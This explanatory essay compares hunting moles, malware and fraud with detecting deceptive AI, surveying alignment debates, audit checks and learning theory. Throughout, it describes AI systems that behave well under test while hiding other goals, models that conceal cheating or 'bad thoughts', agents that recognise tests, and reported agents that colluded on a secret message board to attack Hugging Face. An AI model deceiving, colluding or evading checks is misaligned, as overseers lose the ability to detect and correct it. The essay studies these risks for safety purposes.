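# Learning by trial and error against hidden opponents: counterintelligence, computer security, fraud detection and deceptive AI

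## Why hidden opponents make trial and error difficult

A hidden opponent does harm while trying to keep the defender from knowing he is there. The classic example is a spy inside an intelligence service. People who write malicious software or commit fraud are also hidden opponents, and some researchers worry that an advanced AI system could become one. Security services, software firms and banks have worked against such opponents for decades, mostly by trial and error. They try a defence, see where it fails, change it and try again. People disagree about how well this works when the opponent hides his successes.

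### The loop, and where hiding breaks it

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) describes the usual way technical fields progress. People try designs, see what goes wrong and repeat until the thing works. A plumber who has no idea why a pump leaks can keep replacing seals until the leak stops, because he can see water on the floor after a bad repair. If he couldn't see the water, he could keep trying repairs, but he would have no way to tell which ones worked.

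Failures can go unnoticed even without an opponent. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers for every reduction in the error messages that reach his dashboard. The developers soon stop writing code that reports errors, so the programs fail silently and the customers are no better off. In another of his examples, leaded petrol, trial and error failed because the feedback was too slow. Engines ran more smoothly on it, and only a test lasting decades, on a whole population, could have shown what the lead did to people.

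Unlike a passive hazard such as lead, a hidden opponent can react. In August 1945 Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet intelligence, gave the FBI the names of more than 80 Soviet agents. The FBI informed the British, and Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer who was himself a Soviet spy, warned Moscow. According to *Espionage Against America* (Major and Oleson 2017), the Soviet service then froze its whole American network. When the FBI began to investigate the people Bentley had named, none of them was actively spying, so the FBI observed innocent behaviour even though its information was good.

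### Who hides, and how the defender finds out

A mole is an employee of an intelligence service who secretly works for a rival one. The colleagues who look for him work in counterintelligence, which protects secrets and officers from betrayal. According to The New Republic, Richard Helms, who ran the CIA under Presidents Johnson and Nixon, advised his successors never to go home at night without wondering where the mole was. But moles are seldom found by wondering. *Treason 101*, an undated US government security guide, lists four ways in which spies come to light: a source inside the foreign intelligence service names them, routine monitoring picks them up, a friend or spouse reports them, or they make a mistake. By its count, defectors or sources on the other side exposed about half of the Americans with security clearances who were arrested for espionage. Robert Hanssen, who spied for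 Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades, was also exposed this way, as Graves (2026) points out in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*.

In *Cold War Spies*, Taylor and Snow (1997) collected the cases of 139 Americans charged with spying, and were amazed at how badly many of them had gone about it. Since 1976 at least 16 had telephoned the Soviet embassy or walked in to offer secrets, and each time FBI officers met the volunteer, bought what he had and arrested him. One man threw his package over the embassy wall, and the Soviets thought it was a bomb and called the Washington fire department. These failures made Taylor and Snow worry that a careful spy might be very hard to catch.

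Malware is software written to damage computers or steal from them. Its author hides from the computer's owner and from the firms that sell protection. Traditional antivirus programs compare each file with a list of signatures, which are patterns taken from earlier attacks, so attackers have an obvious reason to avoid matching anything on the list. Many intruders now bring little software of their own. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, describes criminals and spies who use a network's built-in functions and legitimate tools, against which signatures alone are not enough.

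Victims often learn of an intrusion from somebody else. In the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the organisation found the first evidence itself 52 per cent of the time, an outside party told it in 34 per cent of cases, and the attacker told it in 14 per cent. Attackers who want a ransom have a reason to reveal themselves, and they were the first to tell the victim in 44 per cent of ransomware cases, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand payment. Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is in a network before the victim learns of him, and the median was 14 days. That median and these percentages cover only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered.

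Fraud works by passing off a dishonest transaction as an honest one. Payments made with stolen card details are hidden among ordinary ones, and a bank has only a moment to decide whether to let each one through. The bank learns of many of its mistakes when customers dispute purchases they never made. Other frauds have no customer who will report them. When a policyholder exaggerates an insurance claim, only the policyholder knows the true size of the loss, and people who launder money through an account have no reason to tell the bank.

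### What the defender can count

Ground truth is what was actually the case, such as who was a spy or which payment was fraudulent, rather than what the defender believed. The detection rate is the share of all hidden adversaries that the defender catches. An agency knows how many spies it has arrested but not how many there were in total, so it cannot calculate its detection rate.

Suppose one agency has 10 moles and catches 20 per cent of them, while another has 2 moles and catches both. Each reports 2 arrests, although the first still has 8 moles at work. If the first agency doubles its detection rate, it reports 4 arrests and looks to an outsider like the worse place to keep a secret. An agency that wants to know whether a recent change to its vetting helped has the same problem as the outsider, because a rise in arrests can mean better detection or more moles.

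Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, a study for the US Department of Defense, found that reported cases of espionage doubled from the 1950s to the 1970s and doubled again in the 1980s. They could not say whether more Americans were spying. The Carter administration had decided in 1977 to prosecute spies aggressively, which would have made public some cases that earlier governments dealt with quietly, and counterintelligence may also have improved. They also could not tell from their sources how many spies had gone uncaught. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, extended the same series of studies to 209 people and similarly cautioned that there are undoubtedly more cases which nobody has uncovered.

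Percentages are no better than counts if they cover only the spies who were caught. Taylor and Snow report that 23 per cent of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977 were caught at their first attempt, against 38 per cent from 1978 on. They credit growing skill and a 1978 law that gave investigators a special court for authorising wiretaps on foreign agents. They may be right, but the share would also rise if more incompetent people tried spying, a possibility that Wood and Wiskoff raise about similar figures of their own, or if competent spies stayed hidden. *Treason 101* goes further, claiming that a spy whom no inside source reports still faces a strong likelihood of detection. It bases this on the finding that 47 per cent of those arrested over 20 years were caught within a year of starting, but that figure leaves out spies who were never arrested, so it doesn't measure a spy's chance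 of being caught.

Later evidence occasionally shows roughly how many hidden opponents there were. Major and Oleson report that research in primary sources, including decrypted Soviet cables and files smuggled out by a retired KGB archivist, later identified 541 clandestine Soviet agents in the United States between 1940 and 1950, and that the smuggled files point to as many as 1,000 sources. Wood and Wiskoff count 12 American citizens convicted of espionage in the 1950s. The two counts cover different years and different kinds of people, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate, but they give some idea of how far the number of spies caught can fall below the number operating.

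A defender can always catch more opponents by suspecting more people, but this also produces more false positives, which are innocent people, files or payments flagged as hostile. The number of false positives for each opponent caught depends on the base rate, the share of hostile cases among all the cases examined. Taylor and Snow put the proportion of people with access to classified information who ever commit treason below 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000. The real figure may be higher, because nobody can count the spies who were never caught. Suppose, though, that 10 of a million cleared employees are spies, and that a test flags 80 per cent of spies and only 1 per cent of loyal staff. It will flag 8 spies and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one accusation in a thousand will be correct. Investigators who checked the first few hundred names without finding a spy might well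 discard the test, even though it catches most spies.

Counterintelligence investigators could not be sure that the people they had cleared were innocent. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of the agency's Soviet sources to the KGB, passed his polygraph examinations while he was spying. An investigator who suspected him and then trusted the polygraph would have wrongly recorded that suspicion as a false positive.

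Feedback delay is the time between a defender's error and the day he learns of it. When the KGB seized the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1985, the losses were obvious to the CIA. Smithsonian Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, We Still Don’t Truly Know Who Betrayed These Spies* recounts that the agency set up a small mole-hunting unit in October 1986, that Ames was arrested only in 1994, and that some of the betrayals remain unexplained. For most of that time the CIA knew that it had failed but not which of its safeguards had let the traitor through, so it could correct little. A late answer can also be out of date. Taylor and Snow pass on a reviewer's suggestion that the CIA may have struggled to find people like Ames, who wanted money, because it was looking for people like Philby, who believed in communism.

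### Deceptive alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the ends its makers intend. Iterative alignment means doing this by trial and error. The makers build a system, find and correct its faults, and apply the lessons to the next generation. They often correct faults with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the outputs they liked. Wentworth thinks that if trial and error works for alignment, humanity probably survives the arrival of AI that could otherwise destroy it, so researchers should worry about the ways it might fail.

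One such way is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and testing because it expects this to serve different goals later. Evan Hubinger and colleagues defined the term in 2019 to describe a hypothetical case. Stephen Casper's *EIS VIII* (2023) quotes their definition and breaks it into conditions. The system must have a goal that extends beyond the next adjustment of its parameters, the internal numbers that training changes. It must understand that training is selecting it for some other goal. It must also expect training to alter it if it acts on its own goal now. Under those conditions, behaving well is the system's best way of keeping its goal intact, so its trainers see the same behaviour they would see if it shared their goal.

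Casper also retells an example by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a system wants power but cannot tell a test from real use. It decides to behave badly only when it sees the solution to some cryptographic puzzle, such as the factors of a particular enormous number. The testers do not have the solution, so none of their tests will trigger the bad behaviour. Casper writes that deception differs from other kinds of failure because developers lack good feedback signals for fixing it.

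Some concealment by AI systems is no longer hypothetical. Graves describes a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that one of them cheated on a training task. As it cheated, a tool that translates its internal activity into words showed it considering how to avoid detection. Hiding one act of cheating is much less than keeping a goal secret throughout training, so the case does not establish deceptive alignment, but it does make the possibility harder to dismiss.

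People disagree sharply about whether iterative alignment could cope with a system of this kind. Scott Alexander mocks the hopeful side in a parable, *Nicholas Decker in Hell*, in which a demon explains why he does not fear a revolt by humans who will soon be stronger than he is and outnumber him a thousand to one. He has beaten them after every mistake, he says, and their last escape attempt was months ago. But the demon would have seen the same evidence whether the humans had given up or were biding their time. The record of AI systems is short, and a system that successfully deceived its makers would not appear in it as a deceiver. This is the main reason for both sides to look at mole hunting, malware defence and fraud detection, where defenders have lived through many such quiet periods and have sometimes learned afterwards, from a defector or an angry customer, what was going on.

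## The view that concealment defeats trial and error

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth describes an executive who paid software developers more when a dashboard showed few errors. Developers whose programs happened to fail silently earned more than those whose programs reported errors, so silent failure could spread without anyone meaning to cheat. Wentworth thinks that training an AI system on human feedback works the same way, removing the faults people notice and leaving the ones they overlook. This can happen even with a weak system, because people repeatedly overlook some kinds of mistake. He calls the method "uniquely terrible" because it is the only alignment scheme he knows of that makes problems harder to see. He thinks one of the most likely failures is that a company notices a problem early and trains its model until the problem no longer shows.

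Companies and governments have always given their staff reasons to hide bad news, and Wentworth argues that humanity survived this because twentieth-century technology made it hard to wipe out the species. The public usually learned of a hidden problem after a disaster, but plenty of people were still alive to investigate. A commenter on the essay offered another explanation, that an organisation that hides its problems usually collapses before it can do outsiders much harm. The company goes bankrupt or the government loses an election, and its members join healthier organisations. Another commenter doubted that this would protect anyone from an AI system, because it may not consist of individuals with goals of their own.

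Wentworth writes about hidden problems in general. He counts deception by an AI among the most immediately dangerous ways for trial and error to fail, but not among the most robust. Some of his examples involve no deceiver. In one, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works, and publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether the design could easily become a bomb. Testing whether the generator produces power would never have raised that question. In another example, a medieval lord watches a stranger make gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little to tell which is right. A mole hunter who hears two defectors accuse different colleagues may not be much better able to tell.

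### What slower progress adds

Wentworth mentions a sudden leap in capabilities as one well-known reason to expect trial and error to fail, since the makers of the first system after the leap would have to get it right the first time. A commenter suggested that the real obstacle was irreversible catastrophe, and Wentworth agreed. The makers have only as many tries as they can fit in before the catastrophe. Slower progress would allow them some tries, where a sudden leap allows none, but it would not solve the problem, because each new system would be more capable than the one on which they tested their last fix.

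Extra rounds of testing are useful if failures are visible. Suppose a hidden fault has a 5 per cent chance of revealing itself in each round. The chance that the makers have seen it is 40 per cent after 10 rounds and 87 per cent after 40, so going four times as slowly is well worth the trouble. If the fault never reveals itself, they learn no more about it from 40 rounds than from 10. In an intermediate case, each round of correction makes the fault harder to see. If its chance of appearing starts at 5 per cent and halves each round, the makers have less than a 10 per cent chance of ever seeing it, however many rounds they run.

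Slower progress leaves more time to build better instruments. Wentworth told one commenter that making hard-to-see problems visible is one of the main approaches, and that this is the central reason to value interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. The concealment view is therefore compatible with slowing down, but it implies that AI developers should use much of the extra time to find problems they cannot yet see.

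### The slave who learns to wait

Scott Alexander's 2026 parable is about the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who expects people to make AI safe the way engineers made flying safe, by fixing one fault at a time. In it, Decker falls into Hell and becomes a slave. The demons are enormous but so slow that a one-minute task takes them hours. After enough beatings, he stops trying to escape. Then he overhears their plan to clone him and a dozen friends a million times each, and to give the clones super-strength and access to the astral plane, the source of most of the demons' power.

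Besides the demon who relies on further beatings, Nicholas questions a duke and an old scholar. The duke says that demons can learn to control strong slaves only by experimenting on them, so there is no point in theorising until they exist. He suggests that some slaves could report on the others. The scholar proposes making slave traders buy insurance, which would give them a reason to train their slaves well. Nicholas asks whether the humans will simply obey while they are weak and revolt once they are strong. The scholar hits him several times with a club and says that he has now trained him not to want that.

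Nicholas's question was the clearest warning the demons got, and they beat him for asking it. A slave who saw this would keep such thoughts to himself, and the demons would take his silence as progress. Alexander makes the same point about a child punished for stealing biscuits. The child may come to accept the rule, fear his parents, or learn not to get caught. The biscuits stop disappearing in each case, so the parents cannot tell which has happened. AI companies, he argues, reward their models for passing tests, including badly made tests that no honest attempt can pass, and penalise them when they are caught cheating. He expects this to teach the models to cheat without being caught, and he cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a sign that models already scheme to beat their tests.

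Alexander assumes in the parable that Nicholas wants to be free, but he does not claim that today's AI systems want this, and he places them somewhere between aeroplanes and people. He also accepts that punishment sometimes produces real loyalty, since a few slaves have died defending their masters in revolts that succeeded. And he acknowledges early evidence that misbehaviour learned in one kind of training does not readily spread to other settings. The parable therefore leaves open whether an AI system would be loyal or would wait for a chance to be free.

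### A test that nobody can run beforehand

According to *IABIED Book Review*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anybody built it with anything like current techniques. Their online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides the history of AI into two periods. Before is the period when an AI system cannot kill its makers or resist correction, and After begins when it can. The makers can do all their testing Before, but their methods have to work After.

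They imagine someone who considers making his colleague Bob the dictator of a country and first tries him out as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and could still beat him up and deny him the job. His good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Testers might try to fool an AI system into believing that it had a real chance to seize power. But a system that falls for fake weapons is less capable than one that recognises real ones, so they would be testing the wrong system. A good enough theory of how AI minds work might let testers predict how a system would act with real power, but nobody could fully check that theory Before either.

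Experiments done Before may still teach us something. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves point out that engineers have sometimes built space probes that worked on the first attempt, in conditions they could not reproduce on Earth, because they had strong theories and robust tools. They argue that AI research has neither.

Yudkowsky had compared AI safety with computer security years before the book. In *AI safety mindset* (2017), he writes that people who defend computers face intelligent adversaries who will look for any flaw, and that designing an AI smarter than its designers without making it an adversary puts a similar strain on human ingenuity. He describes a programmer who invents a quick method of encryption and cannot read the scrambled output. The programmer imagines an attacker who also sees meaningless output and gives up, when he should imagine one who keeps trying. Developers who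 run a few tests on an AI system and find nothing wrong may be making the same mistake.

His dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* distinguishes adding obstacles from removing a weakness. A computer that stores its users' passwords in a file is vulnerable to anyone who steals the file. If the file is encrypted, the thief also has to steal the key, but the computer must keep that somewhere. The better design lets the computer check a password without storing it. On this view, a defender who adds a safeguard after each break-in is adding obstacles, which a determined opponent will get round.

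*Extreme Security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the comparison on the grounds that a sensible security adviser asks which attacker a client is likely to face, while people who write about alignment often assume a mind with exactly the traits it needs to kill everyone. This criticism is fair when a writer assumes the worst case without arguing for it. Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for it, but their argument depends on the AI being as capable as they expect.

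They also doubt that early warnings would prevent disaster. *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, another supplement, describes OceanGate, a company that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. OceanGate told its critics that sensors would warn of any weakness. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency, and in June 2023 the hull imploded and killed everyone aboard. OceanGate had the feedback but didn't know how to read it, so this isn't a case of concealment. It does suggest that a defender could fail even if the opponent accidentally revealed something.

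Yudkowsky and Soares add that people might learn to read the signs if they could reset the world after destroying it and try again a few dozen times. So they think trial and error might work in principle, but that humanity would not survive the failures. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they contrast AI with aviation, which Decker takes as a model, because crash investigators work out in detail what went wrong, whereas an AI company retrains its model until the bad behaviour is rare.

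### The argument as premises

None of these writers sets out the whole case in the following form, but together they supply it.

1. A defender who relies on trial and error corrects only the failures he can detect. This is true almost by definition.
2. The opponent can hide every sign of hostility for as long as it chooses. This is empirical.
3. Correcting the signs that do appear rewards hiding, so the opponent becomes harder to detect. This is empirical.
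4. The first failure that the defender sees comes too late for him to survive it. This is empirical.
5. Therefore trial and error will not save the defender.

If an opponent can hide everything from the start, the conclusion follows without the premise that correction rewards hiding. The premise matters because it explains how an opponent who lies badly at first could learn to lie well. *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn’t that help?*, also from the book's supplement, supports the premise with an OpenAI experiment in which a model penalised for "bad thoughts" learned to hide them.

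Hiding every sign would be hard for any opponent, but the argument does not require it. An opponent may be safe if he hides only the signs that point to him, as Aldrich Ames did for years after the CIA knew that it had lost its Soviet sources.

The premise about survival is plainly false for intelligence agencies. The CIA survived Ames, and firms survive most intrusions and frauds. If concealment defeats trial and error in these fields, it does so by making defenders learn slowly or learn the wrong lessons. People might also survive an AI system's failure. A system that expected its makers to replace it soon might gamble on a 10 per cent chance of seizing power, and if it lost, they would find out what it had tried. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a failure would come from a much weaker system and that people might well draw the wrong lesson from it. Their reply gives reason to doubt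 that the warning would be enough, but that is a weaker claim than that no warning could come.

### Does the loop have to work or fail?

Wentworth says his essay was partly prompted by an exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who doubted that Wentworth understood people who value incremental experiment. In the comments, Ngo called the argument "structurally invalid" because it allows only two possibilities, that trial and error works or that it fails. He wrote that human feedback fixes some problems and hides others. If success is a matter of degree, with some threshold above which humanity survives, the fixes could be what gets humanity over it. Ngo thought they probably would be, if AI developers did not overuse human feedback.

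Wentworth replied that companies will do the ordinary correcting anyway, because customers complain and engineers fix what they notice. If that is enough, extra research on human feedback is unnecessary, and if it falls far short, the extra research will not make up the difference. The research matters only in the cases in between, which he considered too unlikely to bother with, though his reply does not show that they are rare. Ngo pointed out that Wentworth had also put the chance of failure close to 1, so he thought success was unlikely too. If Wentworth was wrong about that, Ngo argued, the cases in between might still be the best place to work, even if they made up 5 per cent of the possibilities rather than 50.

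A better reply is that success is a matter of degree, but the makers need a way to tell how far they have succeeded. Suppose a model has 100 serious faults and would be safe to release with 20. Training fixes 60 of them, hides 30 and leaves 10 in view. Ngo is right that the model has improved, but the makers see only 10 of the 40 remaining faults, and they release it. If training had fixed 85 and hidden 5, they would also have seen 10, but only 15 would have remained and the release would have been safe. The makers cannot tell these two cases apart from the visible faults alone, so they need other evidence of how often correction hides a problem instead of fixing it.

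## The view that defenders learn anyway

Scott Alexander wrote his parable in response to *AI Alignment is the Default*, a short post by Nicholas Decker. Decker objected to *AI 2040*, a set of proposals for the world to pause AI development at a high level of capability and use the AI available then to study alignment before continuing. He doubts the pause would achieve much. He thinks researchers make AI safe by fixing particular bugs, and that they will find nothing deep without a real system to work on.

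Decker expects AI safety to develop as aviation safety did. Engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash, he writes, but when metal fatigue in an engine brings one down, regulators require engine inspections and that kind of crash stops. Engineers also run tests, build in redundancy and watch for deviations, so they don't always have to wait for a crash. In his view, if somebody invents flying saucers, engineers will make them safe by the same methods, but they can't start now. He thinks that people who discussed AI on LessWrong in the 2000s made the mistake of starting too early. They imagined a program written as a block of code and did not anticipate machine learning.

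Aviation is a good example. Ask the Pilot's column *Counting Up, Counting Down* cites industry figures showing that airlines made 37 million commercial flights in 2023 and had one fatal crash, of a turboprop in Nepal.

### When the fault is an opponent

An aircraft part that cracks under a certain strain in the laboratory will crack under much the same strain in flight, and finding one crack does not make the next one harder to find. But an opponent can learn when inspections happen and behave well until they are over.

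A reader of Decker's post replied that aviation has faced opponents too. Hijacking procedures relied on hijackers wanting to land and negotiate, which the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did not. Governments and airlines responded with reinforced cockpit doors and a security apparatus that they are still adjusting 25 years later. The reader meant this as an objection, and it does show that opponents are much harder to deal with than cracks. But it also supports Decker's view, because the hijackers had to reveal their plan to carry it out, and afterwards nobody could go on assuming that hijackers would negotiate. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, but aviation survived and could use the lesson.

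Decker proposes having other AIs monitor an AI that hides its motives. He compares this to a dictatorship that can see into its citizens' minds. Another reader objected that the monitors would be less capable than the systems they monitored, and that nobody can yet read an AI's motives with confidence. The monitors might also side with the AI they are monitoring. Alexander recounts on Astral Codex Ten that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over 90 per cent of the agents then using their secret message board joined in. Nobody had appointed those agents as monitors, though, and they might have acted differently if someone had.

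Decker also asks why training an AI not to kill everyone should be so different from training it to write code that solves a problem. One difference is that a developer can run the code and see whether it works.

### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano is far more worried than Decker, but he thinks experiments on today's systems can teach researchers a lot. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, when a failure would be irreversible, but rejects the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before then. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two. Researchers already have toy models of alignment failure to experiment on, standards for interpretability that they cannot yet meet, and theoretical questions to answer.

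Yudkowsky argues that an AI which learns to fool its makers will prevent them from seeing its other problems in advance. Christiano replies that they can study deception itself in advance. In his view, if they fail to solve it, they are doomed whatever the other problems are, and if they succeed, they can then study the others. So he thinks deception's ability to hide other problems has little effect on the overall chance of success.

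Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities until it was ready to strike. Developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, which weeds out any that hold back, so people should see a slightly weaker version of a dangerous ability before they see the dangerous one. This is a good reply to the fear that an AI will pretend to be stupid, but a weaker one to the fear that it will perform very well and lie about its aims. Kim Philby rose to a senior post in British intelligence by showing his talent while hiding that he worked for the Soviet Union. Christiano grants that, at some level of capability, systems with a wide range of motives would all perform well in training.

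Christiano worries more about whether anyone will act on what researchers learn. Engineers often settle arguments about method when their failures become too obvious to ignore. But a company may be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force it to solve the problem until it is too late. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

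### Several checks and a way back

Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, has proposed a way to learn from failures before they do serious harm. He calls it *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), after the barriers that keep bowling balls out of the gutter. Developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, and at several points they audit it by many methods at once, such as examining its internal workings or trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, change it and try again. They keep monitoring after release and repeat the process if a serious warning sign appears.

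The rewinding improves on what Alexander's demons did. They beat Nicholas and kept him, so he remembered the beating and knew what not to mention. Bowman's developers would instead go back to a version of the model from before the faulty training.

Bowman expects about half a dozen good checks to catch any dangerous misalignment in an early system with roughly the abilities of a human expert, though he does not trust any one check alone. To get past them all, the system would have to plan harm without any sign of it in its written reasoning or in the parts of its internal activity that people can read. It would also have to tell real opportunities to do harm from a great many fake ones.

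This depends on how independent the checks are. If each of six checks misses half of all misaligned models, and they fail independently, all six together miss only 1 model in 64. But if 1 misaligned model in 10 can recognise a test and so defeat every check, and each check independently misses half of the rest, the six together miss more than 11 per cent. Adding more checks with the same weakness cannot bring that figure below 10 per cent. Dung and Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether alignment techniques are independent safety mechanisms or share their failures.

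A pass also means less if good models are rare. Suppose the six independent checks never reject a good model. If training produces a good model half the time, only 1 in 65 of the models that pass is misaligned. If it produces one once in 100 attempts, about 60 per cent of those that pass are misaligned. Developers who have failed many times before a pass should therefore suspect that good models are rare. Bowman writes that each round applies some selection pressure against the checks. He thinks developers with excellent checks might plausibly repeat the process thousands of times, but with two or three checks, a handful of rounds could be too many.

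Bowman supports his optimism by noting that Anthropic has seen essentially no naturally misaligned model that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. But Anthropic would learn of such a model only if the model's later behavior revealed the misalignment. There is better evidence that people learn from working on real systems. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Bowman discusses a six-month study of the risk that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would sabotage its users or makers. Working on a model in actual use exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. The study taught people about how to assess a model, but it does not show how often a model could fool the assessors.

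### Harm leaves traces

Richard Bejtlich argued in TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) that once an intruder is inside, the defender has to notice only one sign of him to start an investigation. This reverses the common saying in security that an intruder has to find only one way in, while the defender has to guard them all. If, for example, an intruder has a 2 per cent chance of being noticed on each computer he enters, the defender has about a 10 per cent chance of noticing him if he enters 5 computers and about a 98 per cent chance if he enters 200.

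An intruder can reduce the risk of detection by leaving sooner and stealing less. Bejtlich writes in TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009) that both are good for the defender. Similarly, a mole who never contacts Moscow is very hard to catch but does Moscow little good.

Defenders can learn more from opponents who keep coming back. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, describe how the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin dealt with well-resourced intruders whose campaigns lasted years. They divide an intrusion into phases and use what they learn from one attempt to stop the next. SANS's *Security Intelligence Defining APT Campaigns*, by a member of the same team, describes seven phases, each with its own indicators, such as the internet address that the intruder's software contacts for instructions. Reusing an address helps the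 defender link two attempts, but changing everything each time takes the intruder a lot of extra work. MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, reports successes from this approach in several organisations and criticises commercial products for treating every attack as a separate event.

These are mostly practitioners describing their own methods, but the argument is sound as long as the harm grows with the opponent's activity. Sometimes it doesn't. A mole can betray every source he knows of in one meeting, and if he then stops, the defender has very little to find.

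The defender also has to see the traces and understand them. Bejtlich admits that detection depends on what the security team can see, and the team often can't control that because other people own the computers. Alexander reports that some of OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate with one another in June 2026, and that OpenAI noticed the odd traffic and shut it down without working out what was going on. In July the agents found a better way, and 1,200 of them formed the message board from which they organised the Hugging Face attack.

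### Surviving without improving

Intelligence services, banks and software firms have survived, but they could have done so without learning much. A fraudster needs the bank to stay open, and a mole is useful only while the agency keeps employing him. A bank can also absorb its losses or pass them on to its customers.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to John Wentworth, argues that many fields make progress despite problems as awkward as those of alignment. The post imagines a very careful group trying to turn a mostly obedient AI into a reliably correctable one. Its guesses for the group's chances of survival are 75 per cent against sudden jumps in capability, 50 per cent against deception and 30 per cent against confusion about the goal, or about 11 per cent overall. A commenter answered that fields make progress when they have some way around the problem, such as customers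 who can recognise a bad product, and that those without one mostly make no progress or "end up 'faking it'".

Computer security shows that a field can survive without gaining the advantage over its opponents. Attackers have had the advantage for over 50 years, according to Jason Healey's *Is Cyberspace Becoming More Defensible and Resilient?*, and shifting it became an explicit American goal only in 2023. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* that people ask him all the time who is winning and that he can give only a "hand-wavy answer".

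Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, found that defenders have improved. Organisations took more than 400 days to detect and eject an intruder in 2011 and now take about a dozen. In one testing firm's scans, the share of applications without any of the most critical kinds of web security flaw rose from 32 per cent in 2020 to 52 per cent in 2025. But since 2008 a typical firm has become 3.7 times more likely to suffer an incident, and the median loss has risen about fifteenfold.

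Better defence may be part of the reason losses have risen. Healey and Jain suggest that it drives the weakest attackers out of business and leaves the most dangerous, so defenders have to keep improving just to keep pace. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. Losses could also have risen because firms now depend more on computers, and they might have risen further if defenders had learned nothing. So neither the loss figures nor the defenders' survival can show whether defenders have learned.

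### When trial and error works

One reader of Wentworth's essay pointed out that fields differ in how prompt and accurate their feedback is and in how many trials they can make. This suggests that concealment makes trial and error harder in every field but defeats it only in some, depending on five conditions.

1. The truth arrives. The defender eventually finds out which cases were hostile, including those he missed. This usually happens with stolen cards but seldom with exaggerated insurance claims.
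2. It arrives soon enough. The defender learns of his error while the opponent still uses the same methods. The CIA had to wait more than eight years in the Ames case.
3. It comes from many cases. An agency that uncovers one mole in a decade can't tell whether its vetting is bad or it was unlucky.
4. The defender can provoke it on purpose. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks. Bowman wants researchers to build deliberately misaligned models and see whether they get past the checks, though he warns that if none does, this is only indirect evidence of safety.
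5. The defender survives his errors. A bank can lose money to a new kind of fraud and be ready for it next year.

Aviation does well on all five, which makes it one of the easiest fields in which to learn by trial and error. A defender who does badly on one can sometimes make up for it with another. For example, developers who can provoke failures in the laboratory can learn from fewer real ones, provided that the opponent behaves the same way in the laboratory as outside it.

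## What learning theory says about hidden feedback

Mathematicians have studied simplified versions of some of these conditions in a field called online learning, where a learner makes a long series of decisions and tries to improve as he goes. They ask how well he can do if he never finds out the truth, finds it out late, or has to give something up to find it out. Their theorems show when concealment makes learning impossible and when it only makes learning slower, but they are about simple games, so we can't use them to determine whether the CIA learned from its mistakes.

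### Regret

A guard decides whether to admit each visitor to a government building. He incurs a loss of 1 for admitting a spy or turning away a loyal visitor, and no loss for a correct decision. His regret is his total loss minus the smallest loss he could have had by making the same choice every time. If 300 of 1,000 visitors were spies, the best fixed policy was to admit everyone, for a loss of 300. If the guard's total loss was 340, his regret is 40.

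Regret usually grows with the number of rounds, T. *Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) explains that if regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed choice. If regret is √T, for example, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the average excess loss per round falls from 0.1 to 0.001. If regret is always a tenth of T, the average excess stays at 0.1 however long the learner continues.

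A guard can have low regret without catching any spies. If 10 of a million visitors are spies and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best fixed policy is to admit everyone, so a guard who does this without checking anyone has zero regret. If missing a spy is 200,000 times as bad as wrongly refusing a visitor, the best fixed policy is to turn everyone away. Low regret is a weak guarantee when the policy used for comparison treats all visitors alike.

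### When the learner never sees his loss

Partial monitoring is the theory of games in which the learner sees a signal instead of his loss or the opponent's choice. Two tables define the game. One gives the learner's loss for each combination of the two players' choices, and the other gives his signal. Both players know the tables in advance, and in each round they choose at the same time.

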